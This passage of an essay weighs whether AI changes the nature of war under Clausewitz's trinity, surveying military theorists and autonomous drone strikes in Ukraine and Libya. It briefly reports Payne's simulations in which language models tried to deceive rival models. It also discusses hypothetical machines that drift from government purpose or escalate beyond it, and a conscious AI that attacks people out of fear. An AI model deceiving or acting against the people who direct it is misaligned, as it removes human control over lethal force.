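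*We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023) argued that machines cannot reason well enough for command, even in principle, because war requires abductive logic, which means working out the likeliest explanation from scanty evidence. Machine learning uses inductive logic, generalising from past cases, and the paper argued that more data and computing power would not change this. Yet a model in Payne's simulation identified a mismatch between its rival's signals and actions, considered deliberate deception and poor impulse control as explanations, and chose to assume deception. This was abductive reasoning, at least in form, but it happened in a text game with a list of thirty possible moves, which is far simpler than a war. The models also never chose to accommodate or withdraw, however hard their rivals pressed them. Real governments sometimes do, so these models are doubtful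 guides to when an enemy will give up.

Alloui-Cros has since studied the question with Payne. They examined nearly 32,000 decisions by language models in a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal, and concluded in 2025 that the models were a new form of strategic intelligence.

His conclusion about war can hold without the old premises, but it becomes more conditional. Passion and policy never depended on AI's limits, and they remain as long as people choose the war and suffer in it. His argument about chance did depend on those limits. In 2022 he could say that commanders would keep their role because no machine could fill it. Now chance keeps its place only if governments choose to keep commanders in that role, or if a machine's judgment counts as the kind of activity Clausewitz had in mind.

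### Milevski's exception

Milevski defends continuity without saying much about what machines can do. His claim that almost no foreseeable development could free strategists from the three forces is robust partly because each force need only matter in some way to a war's causes, conduct or consequences. In a war fought entirely with drones, passion would still be present if hatred between the two countries' peoples had started the war or grew out of it.

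He gives Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as an example of planners ignoring these forces. The planners overlooked the Ukrainian nationalism that Russia's first attack in 2014 had provoked, so they could not allow for the accidents and friction that ordinary Ukrainians caused in the first weeks. A planning program given the same assumptions would have faced the same friction from civilians.

Milevski's argument does best of the continuity arguments on the removal test. It fails the proportion test, because he regards changes in the balance as superficial for a general theory, and it barely addresses the definition test, because he assumes that the trinity describes war. His argument depends on strategists being human, and his one exception, an AI capable of doing strategy, would remove that premise. A Big Think article argues that technology will not change war's nature, but it raises a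 similar possible exception, that AI might do so once artificial brains make the decisions.

Milevski wrote in March 2026 as if AI could not yet make strategy. Payne's simulation, published the month before, suggests that AI may be closer to doing so than Milevski assumed, at least in games. But an AI that can make strategy changes little until a government puts it in charge.

Even then, hatred and chance would remain. The machine would face an angry population, and its orders would still go wrong. Payne built such accidents into his crises by having the program occasionally replace a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew it was an accident. But the strategist's own hatred and daring might disappear. War's nature could still be called unchanged if the trinity describes only the conditions that strategists face, but there would be good reason to disagree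 if it also describes the people who wage war.

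## The case that AI changes the nature of war

People who think AI will change the nature of war make two claims, which they often treat as one. The first is about degree, and holds that passion, chance and policy will all survive, but AI will make some of them so much stronger or weaker that war works differently. The second is that war will change in kind if machines begin to make strategic decisions, because only human minds have made them so far. Much of the evidence for the first claim is irrelevant to the second.

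### Doubts at the Pentagon

In January 2017 Robert Work, the American deputy secretary of defence, still used the standard formula. In an interview in Joint Force Quarterly (2017), he described a Pentagon effort to study how technology affected "the character, but not the nature, of war". A few months later he told a conference on AI that he had "sinned", because he was starting to believe "very, very deeply" that AI would change war's nature too. According to Breaking Defense's *War Without Fear* (2017), he joked that he had waited to say so until his boss, James Mattis, an admirer of Colin Gray, was out of the country.

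Work described war as a collision of will, fear, uncertainty and chance, and asked how fear would play out when much of the action was between unmanned systems. He also expected learning machines to give *coup d'œil* to more and more commanders. But he did not think uncertainty would go away. He said analysts could guess what a new Russian tank could do by watching it cross Red Square, while they would learn how good an enemy's AI was only by fighting it.

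These are all changes of degree. Work did not even want machines to take over much of the judgment. He imagined a missile that could choose from a list of five approved targets but would have to dive into the sea or destroy itself if it could not find one. He was advising an AI company when he repeated his claim in Axios' *An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"* (2021). The reporter compared AI to an ideal aide-de-camp more than to a general, and a better aide seems a weak reason to say that war has a new nature.

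Mattis also had doubts. In February 2018 a journalist's question on a flight home from Europe prompted what AFP's *Artificial intelligence poses questions for nature of war* (2018) called an "impromptu seminar". In the official transcript, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Press Gaggle by Secretary Mattis En Route to Washington, D.C.*, he compared war's nature to H2O and described it as an always unpredictable mixture of courage, fear, technology and much else. He thought drones had not changed it, because flying one takes more people than flying a manned aircraft. But he called AI "fundamentally different" because machines could learn and adapt after people released them. He said he was "certainly questioning" his premise that war's nature does not change, but did not yet have the answers.

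Mattis's one argument was that if war ever ran completely on automatic pilot, with everyone a spectator, it would no longer serve a political purpose. That would meet the definition test, because fighting without a political purpose is not war in the usual sense. But a government that lays a minefield and withdraws its troops is also a spectator, and the mines still serve its policy. For Mattis to be right, the machines would have to go on fighting when their government wanted them to stop, or fight for ends that no government had chosen. He expected that some human would always do something, even if only to "open the garage door and let them out".

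### Hoffman's change by degree

Frank Hoffman, a retired Marine officer at the US National Defense University, built on Work's remark in *Will War's Nature Change in the Seventh Military Revolution?* (winter 2017–18). He asked whether strategists had set the standard too high by insisting that a central tendency must vanish before they can say war's nature has changed. Following Echevarria, he adopted a lower standard, which amounts to the proportion test.

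The "seventh revolution" extends a list by the historians MacGregor Knox and Williamson Murray. They counted five upheavals that transformed states and societies as well as armies, from the rise of the modern state to nuclear weapons, and saw a sixth, in information technology, as still under way. Hoffman added autonomy as the seventh. He examined each part of the trinity twice, once for strategy and once for tactics.

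| | Strategic level | Tactical level |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Leaders have less time to decide; starting a war looks cheaper; robots that learn may drift from the government's purpose | Defensive systems fire before anyone can decide whether to |
| Chance | Intelligence is clearer and less biased, but leaders unprepared for the speed miscalculate more | Fatigue and fear cause fewer mishaps; algorithms make more of the decisions |
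| Passion | Bots and social media inflame or pacify whole populations | The public cares less about battles between robots; long wars are easier to sustain |

On policy, Hoffman's main worry is speed. Cyberattacks and very fast missiles may force leaders to authorise responses in advance. He asks whether such speed would take civilians and policy out of the conflict, and he later lists weaker political direction first among the ways autonomy will change war's nature. Yet a government that authorises a response in advance still makes a political decision, though it does so earlier and knows less about the attack.

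Hoffman's forecasts about chance partly offset each other. Machines would not make the mistakes of tired and frightened soldiers, but programs fail, enemies corrupt data, and a system that keeps learning may stop doing what its makers intended. He does not estimate whether friction would rise or fall overall.

Hoffman sees a clearer change in the commander's role. Clausewitz had written that no "apparatus of scientific formulas and mechanics" could produce a commander's insight. Hoffman expects a data-fed "cyber d'œil" to augment that insight or even replace it, although he thinks human genius would still lie in knowing when to break the rules. In a November 2018 talk at West Point, published in *Healthy Skepticism about the Future of Disruptive Technology and Modern War* (Hoffman 2019), he said that Clausewitz might be proved wrong over time. There is a little evidence for this. Work told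 Axios about a Pentagon war game in which less experienced officers with AI beat veterans without it. This was only one game, and Work gave no scores, but it suggests that software can make up for some of the experience Clausewitz prized in commanders.

Hoffman's argument about passion has the best precedent. If robots do the fighting, he thinks, the public may lose interest in its armed forces and feel less connected to what its government does with them. Cabinet wars over minor interests would then be more likely, and they could drag on because few of the nation's people would die. Voters might come to regard any decision to send people into combat as a failure of policy. Clausewitz believed that war's entire nature had changed when eighteenth-century governments fought with little help from their peoples, so by his example the public detachment Hoffman describes would also change war's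 nature.

This would probably not happen in every war, however. *Ghost in the Machine* argues that when a war is existential and the two sides have equal technology, each escalates in response to the other until only large numbers of people can decide the war. Hoffman's quiet wars are therefore most likely when a strong state fights a weak one over something the strong state could do without. The bots he expects governments to use on enemy populations could also strengthen passion rather than weaken it.

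#### Why he concludes both

Hoffman concludes that the nature of war "will be changed" but that its essence as politically directed violence will endure. Taken literally, these conclusions contradict each other, because he defines war's nature as its essence earlier in the same article. They are compatible only if war's nature also includes the relationship among the three tendencies. A large shift in that relationship would then change war's nature, but it would still be war because violence, politics and chance would remain. On this reading, his claim can meet the proportion test, and he does not mean it to meet the removal or definition tests.

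The best reply is that Mewett, whom Hoffman cites for the distinction between nature and character, would call all of this only a dramatic change of character. The telegraph and the radio also sped up decisions, and Hoffman does not explain how much faster decisions must become before war's nature changes.

Hoffman says Clausewitz's link between the three tendencies and the people, army and government is secondary. But most of the changes he describes are in how those groups deal with one another. Voters lose touch with their army, and politicians may prefer an algorithm's calculations to their generals' advice. An article in Military Strategy Magazine objects that theorists who insist on the three tendencies often set the three groups aside. Hoffman's analysis supports that objection, because his case would be hard to make without the groups.

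#### His later articles

In the book review *Winter Isn't Coming, but HAL's Grandkids Are*, Hoffman (2018) predicted that autonomous weapons would not displace the decisions of senior leaders, though the crew of a ship under attack by a swarm might have to trust their lives to an algorithm. He went furthest in *Squaring Clausewitz's Trinity in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* (2019), arguing that war's nature is "largely enduring" but "not immutable", and that AI will introduce a new source of rationalism that alters the relationship within the trinity. He suggested that in some decades this machine calculation and genius might deserve recognition as a new element in war.

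Adding a fourth element would remove none of the others, so it would still meet only the proportion test. Theory probably does not need a fourth element either. A program that works out which targets serve a government's aims seems to belong to policy, and one that estimates a commander's odds seems to belong to chance.

Four years later, after the arrival of generative AI, Hoffman and D'Amelio (2023) found the technology's progress remarkable in *AI's impact on war's enduring nature*, but concluded that AI would affect war's essential nature to a degree without substantially altering it. This claim was, if anything, more modest than Hoffman's earlier one.

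Hoffman's most recent proposal, *The Pentagonian Test* (2026), changes the theory itself by adding technology and economics to Clausewitz's trinity, making five magnets instead of three. Hoffman argues that Clausewitz lived before large-scale industry and centred his model on moral and psychological forces, even pointing to wrestling as a fight that needs no weapons. If technology were part of war's nature, it would be much easier to say that AI changes that nature, but the machine gun and the railway would then have changed it too.

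Hoffman's confidence that war's essence endures depended partly on forecasts. In 2017 he thought "deep-learning AI" was at least a decade away, although the Go-playing program he described in the same article already used it. He also expected that governments would never leave the decision for war to an algorithm. He may be right, but nothing in the nature of war guarantees that governments will choose this.

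### Payne and the strategist's mind

Hoffman mostly considers what happens to the trinity while people still direct the fighting, whereas Kenneth Payne considers war partly directed by something other than a human mind. In *Strategy, Evolution, and War* (2018), Payne argues that AI will transform the nature of war by changing the psychological basis of decisions about violence. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University in 2026, also disputes the assumption that new technology never changes war's nature.

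Payne begins with early humans, who lived under constant threat of attack. A group could win by gathering more fighters than its enemy or by deceiving it. According to Air University Press' review of *Strategy, Evolution, and War*, both methods required people to work out what allies and adversaries wanted, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. Payne thinks strategy is an evolved set of such abilities, along with emotions and mental shortcuts that people hardly notice using. For instance, people settle for a plan that is good enough, and they fight harder to keep what they have than to gain something new. Payne acknowledges that the evidence from prehistory is partly speculative.

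#### Why nuclear weapons did not change it

The obvious objection is that people have announced revolutions in strategy before. Payne (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, responds by arguing that nuclear weapons were not one. Bernard Brodie, a leading American strategist, apparently declared on hearing of the atomic bomb that everything he had written was obsolete, but Payne disagrees. The political scientist Robert Jervis later made a better case for a revolution, arguing that for the first time the losing side in a limited war could annihilate the winner. Payne accepts that this made retaliation far more important, but armies had threatened retaliation before 1945, and nuclear powers could still try to protect their forces or frighten an opponent into giving way.

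Payne cares most about who makes the decisions. In the 1950s and 1960s, some theorists used game theory to work out how a government could use nuclear threats in a calculated way. But leaders behaved quite differently in the Berlin and Cuban crises. Kennedy's advisers were confused and afraid, and they had to guess what Khrushchev wanted and how far he would go. Payne thinks game theory never took the emotion out of strategy, but that AI could.

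Payne argues that an insult to a nation's prestige can make its people fight harder, and that governments often discover what they want, and how badly, only after the fighting starts. A machine with goals fixed in advance might miss such a change and keep escalating to protect a reputation its government no longer cared about. He also attributes part of the defender's advantage, which Clausewitz described, to people's reluctance to lose what they hold. He expects AI, without that reluctance, to favour the attacker.

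The most serious version of this argument depends on a general AI, one able to reason across many kinds of problem. Payne expected narrow programs that fly aircraft or find targets to follow human strategic logic, but he thought a general AI would make decisions in an unfamiliar way. It would lack the human survival instinct and the human need to get along with others, and it would look for the best solution rather than settle for a satisfactory one as people do.

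Payne's claim meets the removal test only if the free activity of the commander's mind, which Clausewitz included in his second tendency, has to be human. A machine in command would then remove that part of the tendency, though hatred between peoples, accidents and political aims could all remain. If the activity does not have to be human, the claim meets the proportion test instead. In neither case does it meet the definition test, because people would still be using violence on one another for political ends.

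#### Replies, and Payne's own revisions

Payne's history suggests one objection. He regards writing as the most revolutionary development in strategy before AI, because it let people set down their strategic thinking and share it. If writing did not change the nature of war, perhaps AI will not either. The comparison is weak on one point, though, because AI, unlike writing, could itself order an attack.

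Another reply is that strategy is only part of war. Alloui-Cros argues in Military Strategy Magazine that war is mainly about fear, pain and moral choice. If so, Payne has shown that AI would change the nature of strategy, but not that it would change the nature of war.

Payne has accepted much of this. In a 2021 Carnegie Council podcast he distinguished two senses of war's nature. As a human activity involving violence, emotion and chance, war would stay the same for a long time, and people would still wage it and suffer from it. But the nature of decision-making would change, starting with tactics. Small decisions by machines would accumulate until a program might combine them into a campaign, moving up reserves to overwhelm an enemy. He expected people to keep a role at the strategic level for the rest of his lifetime, and thought there had to be a "firebreak" somewhere below it, though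 he could not tell where.

He also described a war game by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which people played the United States and China and imagined that both sides had autonomous systems. As he remembered it, the crisis escalated quickly because each side assumed that the other had delegated more to its machines and felt it had to act first. No computers took part, so the players' fear of machines was enough to change their decisions. AI could therefore change strategy well before it makes any strategic decisions itself. But this was an old human fear, which is a point in favour of continuity.

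Language models have weakened Payne's premise that machine minds are alien. In 2018 he expected AI to lack the shortcuts and emotions of human thinking. He later wrote in Engelsberg Ideas that models trained on human language "appear to have absorbed some of our psychology". He cited one study in which anxious wording made a model's later judgments more biased, and another in which GPT-4 passed a test that psychologists give young children to see whether they recognise that other people can hold mistaken beliefs. He still found these minds partly strange, and denied that they were conscious. He reported that in his 2026 simulations of nuclear crises, the models reasoned about their rivals' beliefs and tried to deceive them.

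If machines think about enemies much as people do, putting them in charge changes the basis of strategy less than Payne first supposed. His remaining claim, that humans are no longer the only strategic intelligence, is true even if AI learned from us. An article in Military Strategy Magazine cites recent experiments at the US Army War College and casts doubt on whether language models are suitable for operational and strategic planning in the near term. That objection concerns how soon AI will matter in a real headquarters, and models are improving quickly.

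### Compagnoni and war between machines

In *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?* (2023), a reply to Alloui-Cros, Ares Compagnoni goes further than Payne. He agreed with Alloui-Cros about the AI that existed then, but asked about a system that was both superintelligent and conscious. By superintelligent he meant greatly exceeding people in virtually every field, and he connected consciousness with having intentions of one's own. Today's general-purpose models are far more capable than the narrow programs he described, but they are not superintelligent, and nobody knows how to establish whether a system is conscious.

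Compagnoni first asks whether fighting by such systems would be war. Clausewitz dismissed "war by algebra", in which the two sides compare their strengths and skip the battle, because hatred gets in the way. Two perfectly rational machine commanders might manage it by calculating who would win and then each destroying its own forces to match the result, as two planets do with their populations in an episode of *Star Trek*. Compagnoni thinks this would still be violent, but each side would inflict the violence on itself.

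He has more trouble with purpose and mutual understanding. He regards a machine that "goes rogue" without a freely chosen purpose as an unnatural disaster, not a belligerent. Even a conscious machine might be so far beyond human understanding that the word "war" would no longer apply to a conflict with it, just as people do not wage war on apes or cats. But machines that formed a society with their own norms might wage wars on each other for their own reasons.

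He then goes through the trinity:

- **Chance.** A superintelligence would approach perfect knowledge and adjust to events at once, leaving almost no friction and no need for a commander's genius.
- **Policy.** If each side had a superintelligent machine that would attack relentlessly, the other would have to be ready to respond just as relentlessly. Programmers could set limits beforehand, but policy would count for less after the war began.
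- **Passion.** A conscious machine might value itself so highly that any human activity seemed hostile. It would live in a constant "AI-fear", a hyper-rational passion quite unlike the biological kind.

Compagnoni concludes that in extreme cases one or two elements of the trinity might collapse and that, unexpectedly, only passion might remain constant. Such a collapse would meet the removal test, which no other change described in this debate quite does.

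But his argument combines two different machines to describe a war in which chance and policy fade while a machine's passion survives. The machine that weakens policy is superintelligent but unconscious, and works for people. He assumes that a conscious superintelligence would stay in control of its means and could moderate its own escalation, which sounds like policy with a different policymaker. The machine that feels AI-fear has to be conscious. If the machines were unconscious, any passion left would belong to the people they served.

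There are problems with each element as well. Compagnoni admits that perfect knowledge is impossible, because small errors in a model of a complicated world grow. Chance would also remain if both sides could calculate better. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random, so two perfect players still would not know who would win the next round. Clausewitz called passion blind, but a hyper-rational fear is hardly blind. A machine that attacks because it has calculated that people threaten it has a hostile intention but perhaps no hostile feeling, in which case passion would be the first element to disappear.

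Compagnoni's final position is also closer to Gray's than his title suggests. He says that superintelligent, conscious machines would not change the nature of war, because an "AGI-war" between them would be a new activity with its own nature. Gray likewise held that if war's nature changed, it would become something else. On the definition test, then, both would call fighting between such machines something other than war. They disagree about human wars in which a nearly superintelligent machine takes part. Compagnoni thinks these could have a changed nature and still be wars, but his argument requires chance or policy to shrink almost to nothing while people are still fighting one another.

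## How much combat has been handed to machines

Compagnoni's warring superintelligences are hypothetical, and many of Hoffman's changes were forecasts when he described them. By 2026, armies had delegated enough fighting to software that some of these claims could be compared with events. The degree of delegation in each case depends mostly on who chose the target and who could still have stopped the attack.

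### Drones and robots in Ukraine

Ukrainian drones cause about 95 per cent of Russian losses along the front line, according to NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*. The article summarises an interview in which Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just lost his post as Ukraine's defence minister, said robots and drones should do the fighting whenever possible to save soldiers' lives. But the figure includes all drones, and human pilots fly most of them. A pilot watches through the drone's camera, picks a target and can turn the drone away until the last moment.

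Fedorov announced in April that Ukrainian operators had shot down aerial targets from hundreds and even thousands of kilometres away (The Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine first to scale remotely operated interceptor drones, defense minister says*, 2026). The distance changes the risk to the operators, but they still control the drones remotely.

Ground robots mostly work the same way. They carry supplies to the front and wounded soldiers back, and a few have machine guns. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in April 2026 that they had completed more than 22,000 missions in three months, and that Ukrainian forces had taken a Russian position with only ground robots and drones. Both claims are poor evidence of autonomy, because the missions include supply runs and a robot that a soldier steers by radio also keeps infantry out of an assault.

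The first real delegation comes in the last seconds of an attack. Jamming often cuts the radio link as a drone nears its target, so engineers on both sides of the war in Ukraine have added software that locks on to the target the pilot selected and finishes the dive. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026) describes both armies using drones that sometimes fly these last seconds alone. A person has still chosen the target, so these are not autonomous weapons under the American definition. But if the link is gone, the pilot cannot call off the attack when a civilian car drives up.

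Ukraine has gone further in air defence. In August 2025 it began deploying interceptor drones with human pilots, mainly against Shaheds, the Iranian-designed drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (Varenikova, 2026) reports that less than a year later, AI-driven systems had destroyed dozens of Russian drones. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* reports a combat test in the Kharkiv region, where interceptors hit Shaheds on autonomous guidance during electronic jamming. It is unclear how often a person approves each interception or could stop it. A mistake usually does less harm than in an attack on the ground, because the target has nobody on board. Navies accepted guns that fire automatically at missiles decades ago for much the same reason.

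### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, whom The Insider names as Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. At first it looked like an ordinary attack, and RBC-Ukraine (2026) reported that day that two people had been killed and nine injured.

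The New York Times reported on 24 August that AI had guided a drone that killed three Ukrainians (Kramer 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). The report relied on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. They concluded that operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and pick its exact target there, most likely propane tanks. It crashed into a wall while navigating towards the station.

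The case for autonomy rests on several findings:

- The drone had a camera but no antenna through which an operator could steer it.
- It flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals.
- Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars, in drones of this type.
- The computer's memory was not encrypted. It held terrain images for navigation, and code that Ukrainian experts said showed which objects the drone had learned to recognise and attack.

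These findings are not equally strong. A missing antenna shows that nobody could steer the drone by radio, but a drone that flies to programmed coordinates does not need an antenna either. The terrain images are also inconclusive, because the American Tomahawk cruise missile used stored images to navigate in the 1980s, according to an investigation of Russian long-range weapons by the Ukrainian technology site AIN (2026). Only the target-recognition code shows that the software was meant to choose a target, and the public has only the Ukrainian experts' account of what that code contains.

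The photographs are independent evidence for only part of the Ukrainian account. Times reporters photographed minicomputers inside two unexploded drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. Meduza (2026), an exiled Russian news site, notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. However, Ukraine had found similar wreckage before 6 July. The Ukrainian account is probably right about the type of weapon, though outsiders cannot check exactly what it did on its last flight.

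If the account is right, the drone was an autonomous weapon, and nobody could have stopped it after launch. But its autonomy was narrow, because Russian operators chose the city and the petrol station, and the software only selected among the objects there. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert in Kharkiv, told the Times that it was "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". An anti-radiation missile has similar autonomy but can find only radars, whereas a drone with a camera and a cheap computer can be trained to recognise almost anything.

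The deaths came from a navigation error rather than a choice to kill those three people. Some experts told the Times that AI weapons may be safer than artillery shells, which cannot detect what they will hit. This drone could recognise a propane tank but failed to get around a building. Russian planners, not the software, had decided to send explosives to a civilian petrol station.

Ukraine said that Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Zelensky, said that Russian troops had used another AI-driven drone, the V2U, against petrol stations in Kharkiv that same month (Gwara Media, *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says*, 2026). Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) finds that intercepted V2Us lacked the parts an operator would need to control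 them. Their behaviour on the battlefield suggested that they selected targets independently and coordinated in groups by recognising visual markings.

These weapons still cause a small share of the deaths. In July 2026, UN monitors recorded 437 civilian deaths in Ukraine, 111 of them from short-range drones, according to Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026). Until then, armies had used machine vision on a large scale only for the last seconds of an attack.

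### Whether it was the first

Headlines about the strike made broader claims than the experts did. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) describes what experts believe were the first deaths Russia had caused with no human in the loop. Bondar told the Times more narrowly that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killing civilians. Her claim does not cover soldiers, other armies, undocumented cases or older autonomous weapons such as landmines, which have killed civilians for generations.

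The best-known earlier case is from Libya. In March 2020, forces of the UN-recognised government drove the army of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander, back from around Tripoli. A UN panel of experts reported a year later that drones had "hunted down" the retreating troops and their supply convoys. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish-made drone that circles until it has a target to dive on, and wrote that such weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to their operator.

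News outlets took this to mean that a robot had killed people on its own initiative for the first time, but the panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or show that any of the drones used its autonomous mode in those attacks. Its sentence about "hunting down" also covers ordinary remotely piloted aircraft. The chief executive of STM, the manufacturer, later said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. He had a commercial reason to say so, but the panel published no wreckage, video or code that would contradict him. So it is not known who chose the targets in Libya, or whether an operator could have intervened.

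A Ukrainian test, made public only in June 2026, is a stronger candidate for the first AI attack on soldiers. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), it took place around the middle of 2024 near Chasiv Yar, a contested town west of Bakhmut. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, who heads the drone maker Aero Center, described the test to New Scientist. In his account, as reported by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), quadcopters flew to the front line on a programmed route and then switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they were to find and attack any target in a set area. He said piloted drones later found a couple of dead Russian soldiers.

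Kokhanovskyi inferred from the bodies that the quadcopters had killed them. He could be wrong, because other weapons were also killing people on that busy part of the front, and a manufacturer benefits from the story. If he is right, the operators at Chasiv Yar in 2024 delegated more than those in Zaporizhzhia in 2026, who chose the building to strike. At Chasiv Yar, they chose only an area and left the software to decide whom to attack there. Ukraine apparently left that decision to software once. A Ukrainian commander said his own pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people make the key decisions. However, Fedorov has said that Ukraine is testing drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. Nobody has reported any deaths from those tests.

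The UN and the Red Cross did not endorse any of these claims. On 25 August, a day after the Times article, their leaders warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", which they described as machines autonomously targeting humans. Their joint statement, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published in full, does not mention Zaporizhzhia. An Associated Press report on ABC News, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026), said neither organisation had confirmed that anyone had used autonomous weapons in battle. UN Geneva's *Autonomous weapon controls* referred to "unconfirmed reports" of fully autonomous drones.

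Yet at the same press briefing, Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said that weapons which select and engage targets without further human intervention already exist. The ICRC also called them "already a reality" in its August paper, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). These claims are compatible with the joint statement if it concerns AI that targets people and they concern autonomous weapons in the broad sense, which includes missile interceptors. The Zaporizhzhia drone killed people, but by the Ukrainian account it was looking for propane tanks, so strictly it did not cross the line the joint statement describes. The Chasiv Yar test would have crossed it. In November, governments meeting in Geneva failed to agree to start negotiating binding rules, which ICRC (2026) regretted.

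### Software that finds targets for officers

In the drone attacks, software takes over near the end, after people have decided where to strike. The American armed forces and NATO mostly use AI earlier, to help officers find targets. Their main system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, grew out of Project Maven, which Robert Work founded at the Pentagon in 2017 so that software could search drone footage for objects of interest. The system puts satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map, marks possible targets and helps staff match them with weapons. An officer must then approve each strike.

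American officials said in 2024 that such software had helped them find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. The fullest test so far was the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran at the end of February 2026. A few days into it, Bloomberg reported that the American military was relying on AI as a key tool, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition campaigning for a treaty. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, said in March that AI tools cut some work from hours or days to seconds. He added that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when.

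By Cooper's account, this was human approval, the second level of delegation. Officers chose the targets from what software and analysts put in front of them, and they or their superiors could refuse or cancel a strike. His statement leaves out much of what one would need to judge how much they really decided:

- how many targets the software found before any analyst did;
- how long officers spent on each;
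- how often they rejected a suggestion;
- how many errors in the software's output got through to a strike.

Bloomberg reported in 2024 that one American officer could sign off on up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, which cuts the time for each target from two minutes to 45 seconds. It also reported that soldiers correctly identified a tank about 84 per cent of the time, while Maven managed about 60 per cent and did much worse in snow. The software has surely improved since then, and officers usually have more evidence about a target than one image. Still, an officer who has 45 seconds may be approving the software's choice more than making one. The formal level of delegation would be the same either way, but an officer who mostly approves would contribute much less judgment.

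NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System in 2025 and declared it fully operational in August 2026, meaning that commanders can rely on it for planning and operations. The alliance uses it at its military headquarters, where national officers keep the authority to order attacks. There is no public record of a strike using NATO's version, so it is unknown how much a NATO officer would question its suggestions in a fast-moving war.

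### Levels reached and not reached

| Case | Level of delegation | Who chose the target | Who could have stopped the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most drones and ground robots in Ukraine | Remote control | The pilot | The pilot, while the link held |
| Drones that finish an attack alone | Remote control until the drone locks on | The pilot | After the lock, often nobody |
| American strikes on Iran | Human approval, by official account | Officers, partly from software's suggestions | Officers |
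| NATO's Maven system | Human approval | No known strike | No known strike |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Autonomous weapon | Operators chose the station and software the object | Nobody after launch |
| Chasiv Yar, 2024 | Autonomous weapon, if the account is true | Operators chose the area and software the soldiers | Probably nobody |
| Libya, 2020 | Disputed | Unknown | Unknown |

Armies had reached the first four levels before modern AI. By 2026, cheap autonomous weapons could recognise more kinds of target, and software did more of the sorting before an officer decided.

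No known case reaches the fifth level, AI command of operations. Among the drones, the V2U comes nearest because its aircraft appear to coordinate by following one another's markings, but they are still carrying out an attack that people planned. Maven is nearer in another way, because it helps with planning across a whole campaign, but its users set the objectives and order the strikes. There is also no public evidence that a government has let AI decide whether to go to war. Governments would have reasons to hide either step, so the lack of evidence is less reassuring than it would be for a weapon that leaves wreckage.

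The record therefore favours the view that war's nature is unchanged with respect to policy, since people chose every war described here and set the aims of every known attack. It is weaker evidence about chance, because software has begun to do some of the observing and sorting of information that commanders rely on for their judgment, and the losing side in a drone attack may never learn whether a person or a program picked the target.

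## Whether machines remove chance and human judgment from combat

Clausewitz's second tendency includes both the uncertainty of war and the commander's efforts to deal with it. AI could change one without changing the other. For example, a program might take over a general's work and leave the result of the battle just as uncertain.

### Why Clausewitz thought war could not be calculated

Some military writers of Clausewitz's time, such as Heinrich von Bülow and Antoine-Henri de Jomini, tried to give war fixed principles. Clausewitz objected that they considered only physical quantities and only one side's moves. He argued that fear and courage are part of every military action, and that in war "the will is directed at an animate object that reacts." A plan prompts the enemy to behave differently, so the situation a general planned for may be gone by the time he acts.

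Beyerchen (1992), in *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War*, argues that Clausewitz understood war as what mathematicians now call a nonlinear system. In a linear system, effects are proportional to causes and the whole equals the sum of its parts, so people can solve a problem piece by piece and add up the answers. War meets neither condition. A beaten army loses confidence and some of its men desert or abandon their guns, which lowers its confidence further, so a slightly larger defeat can do far more harm. People also can't work out a fight by studying the two sides separately, because the sides interact, like wrestlers in positions that neither could hold without the other's weight.

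Some nonlinear systems also magnify tiny differences. In the early 1960s the mathematician Edward Lorenz modelled the weather on a computer with three equations, and found that a minute change in the starting values could produce completely different weather. Better measurement helps little in such a system. Suppose a small error in a general's picture of the battlefield doubles every hour, and so grows about a thousandfold in ten hours. Sensors a thousand times more accurate would give him only about ten more hours before the error was as bad as before. Sensors a million times more accurate would give him about twenty.

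This is an analogy, since nobody has equations for war. Beyerchen supports it by showing how well it fits Clausewitz's text, and he does not claim that Clausewitz anticipated the mathematics. He also notes that Clausewitz thought some relationships in war were roughly proportional. For instance, an enemy will usually resist a small demand less than a large one.

The analogy is still useful for working out which kinds of chance a computer could reduce. Beyerchen takes three from the French mathematician Henri Poincaré:

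- Many small causes can combine into a random result, as when shells scatter around a target. Nobody can say where one shell will land, but statistics describes the whole pattern, and computers are very good at statistics.
- One tiny cause can have a large effect, as when a late messenger loses a battle. Better sensors and faster computers catch more of these causes, but they cannot catch them all.
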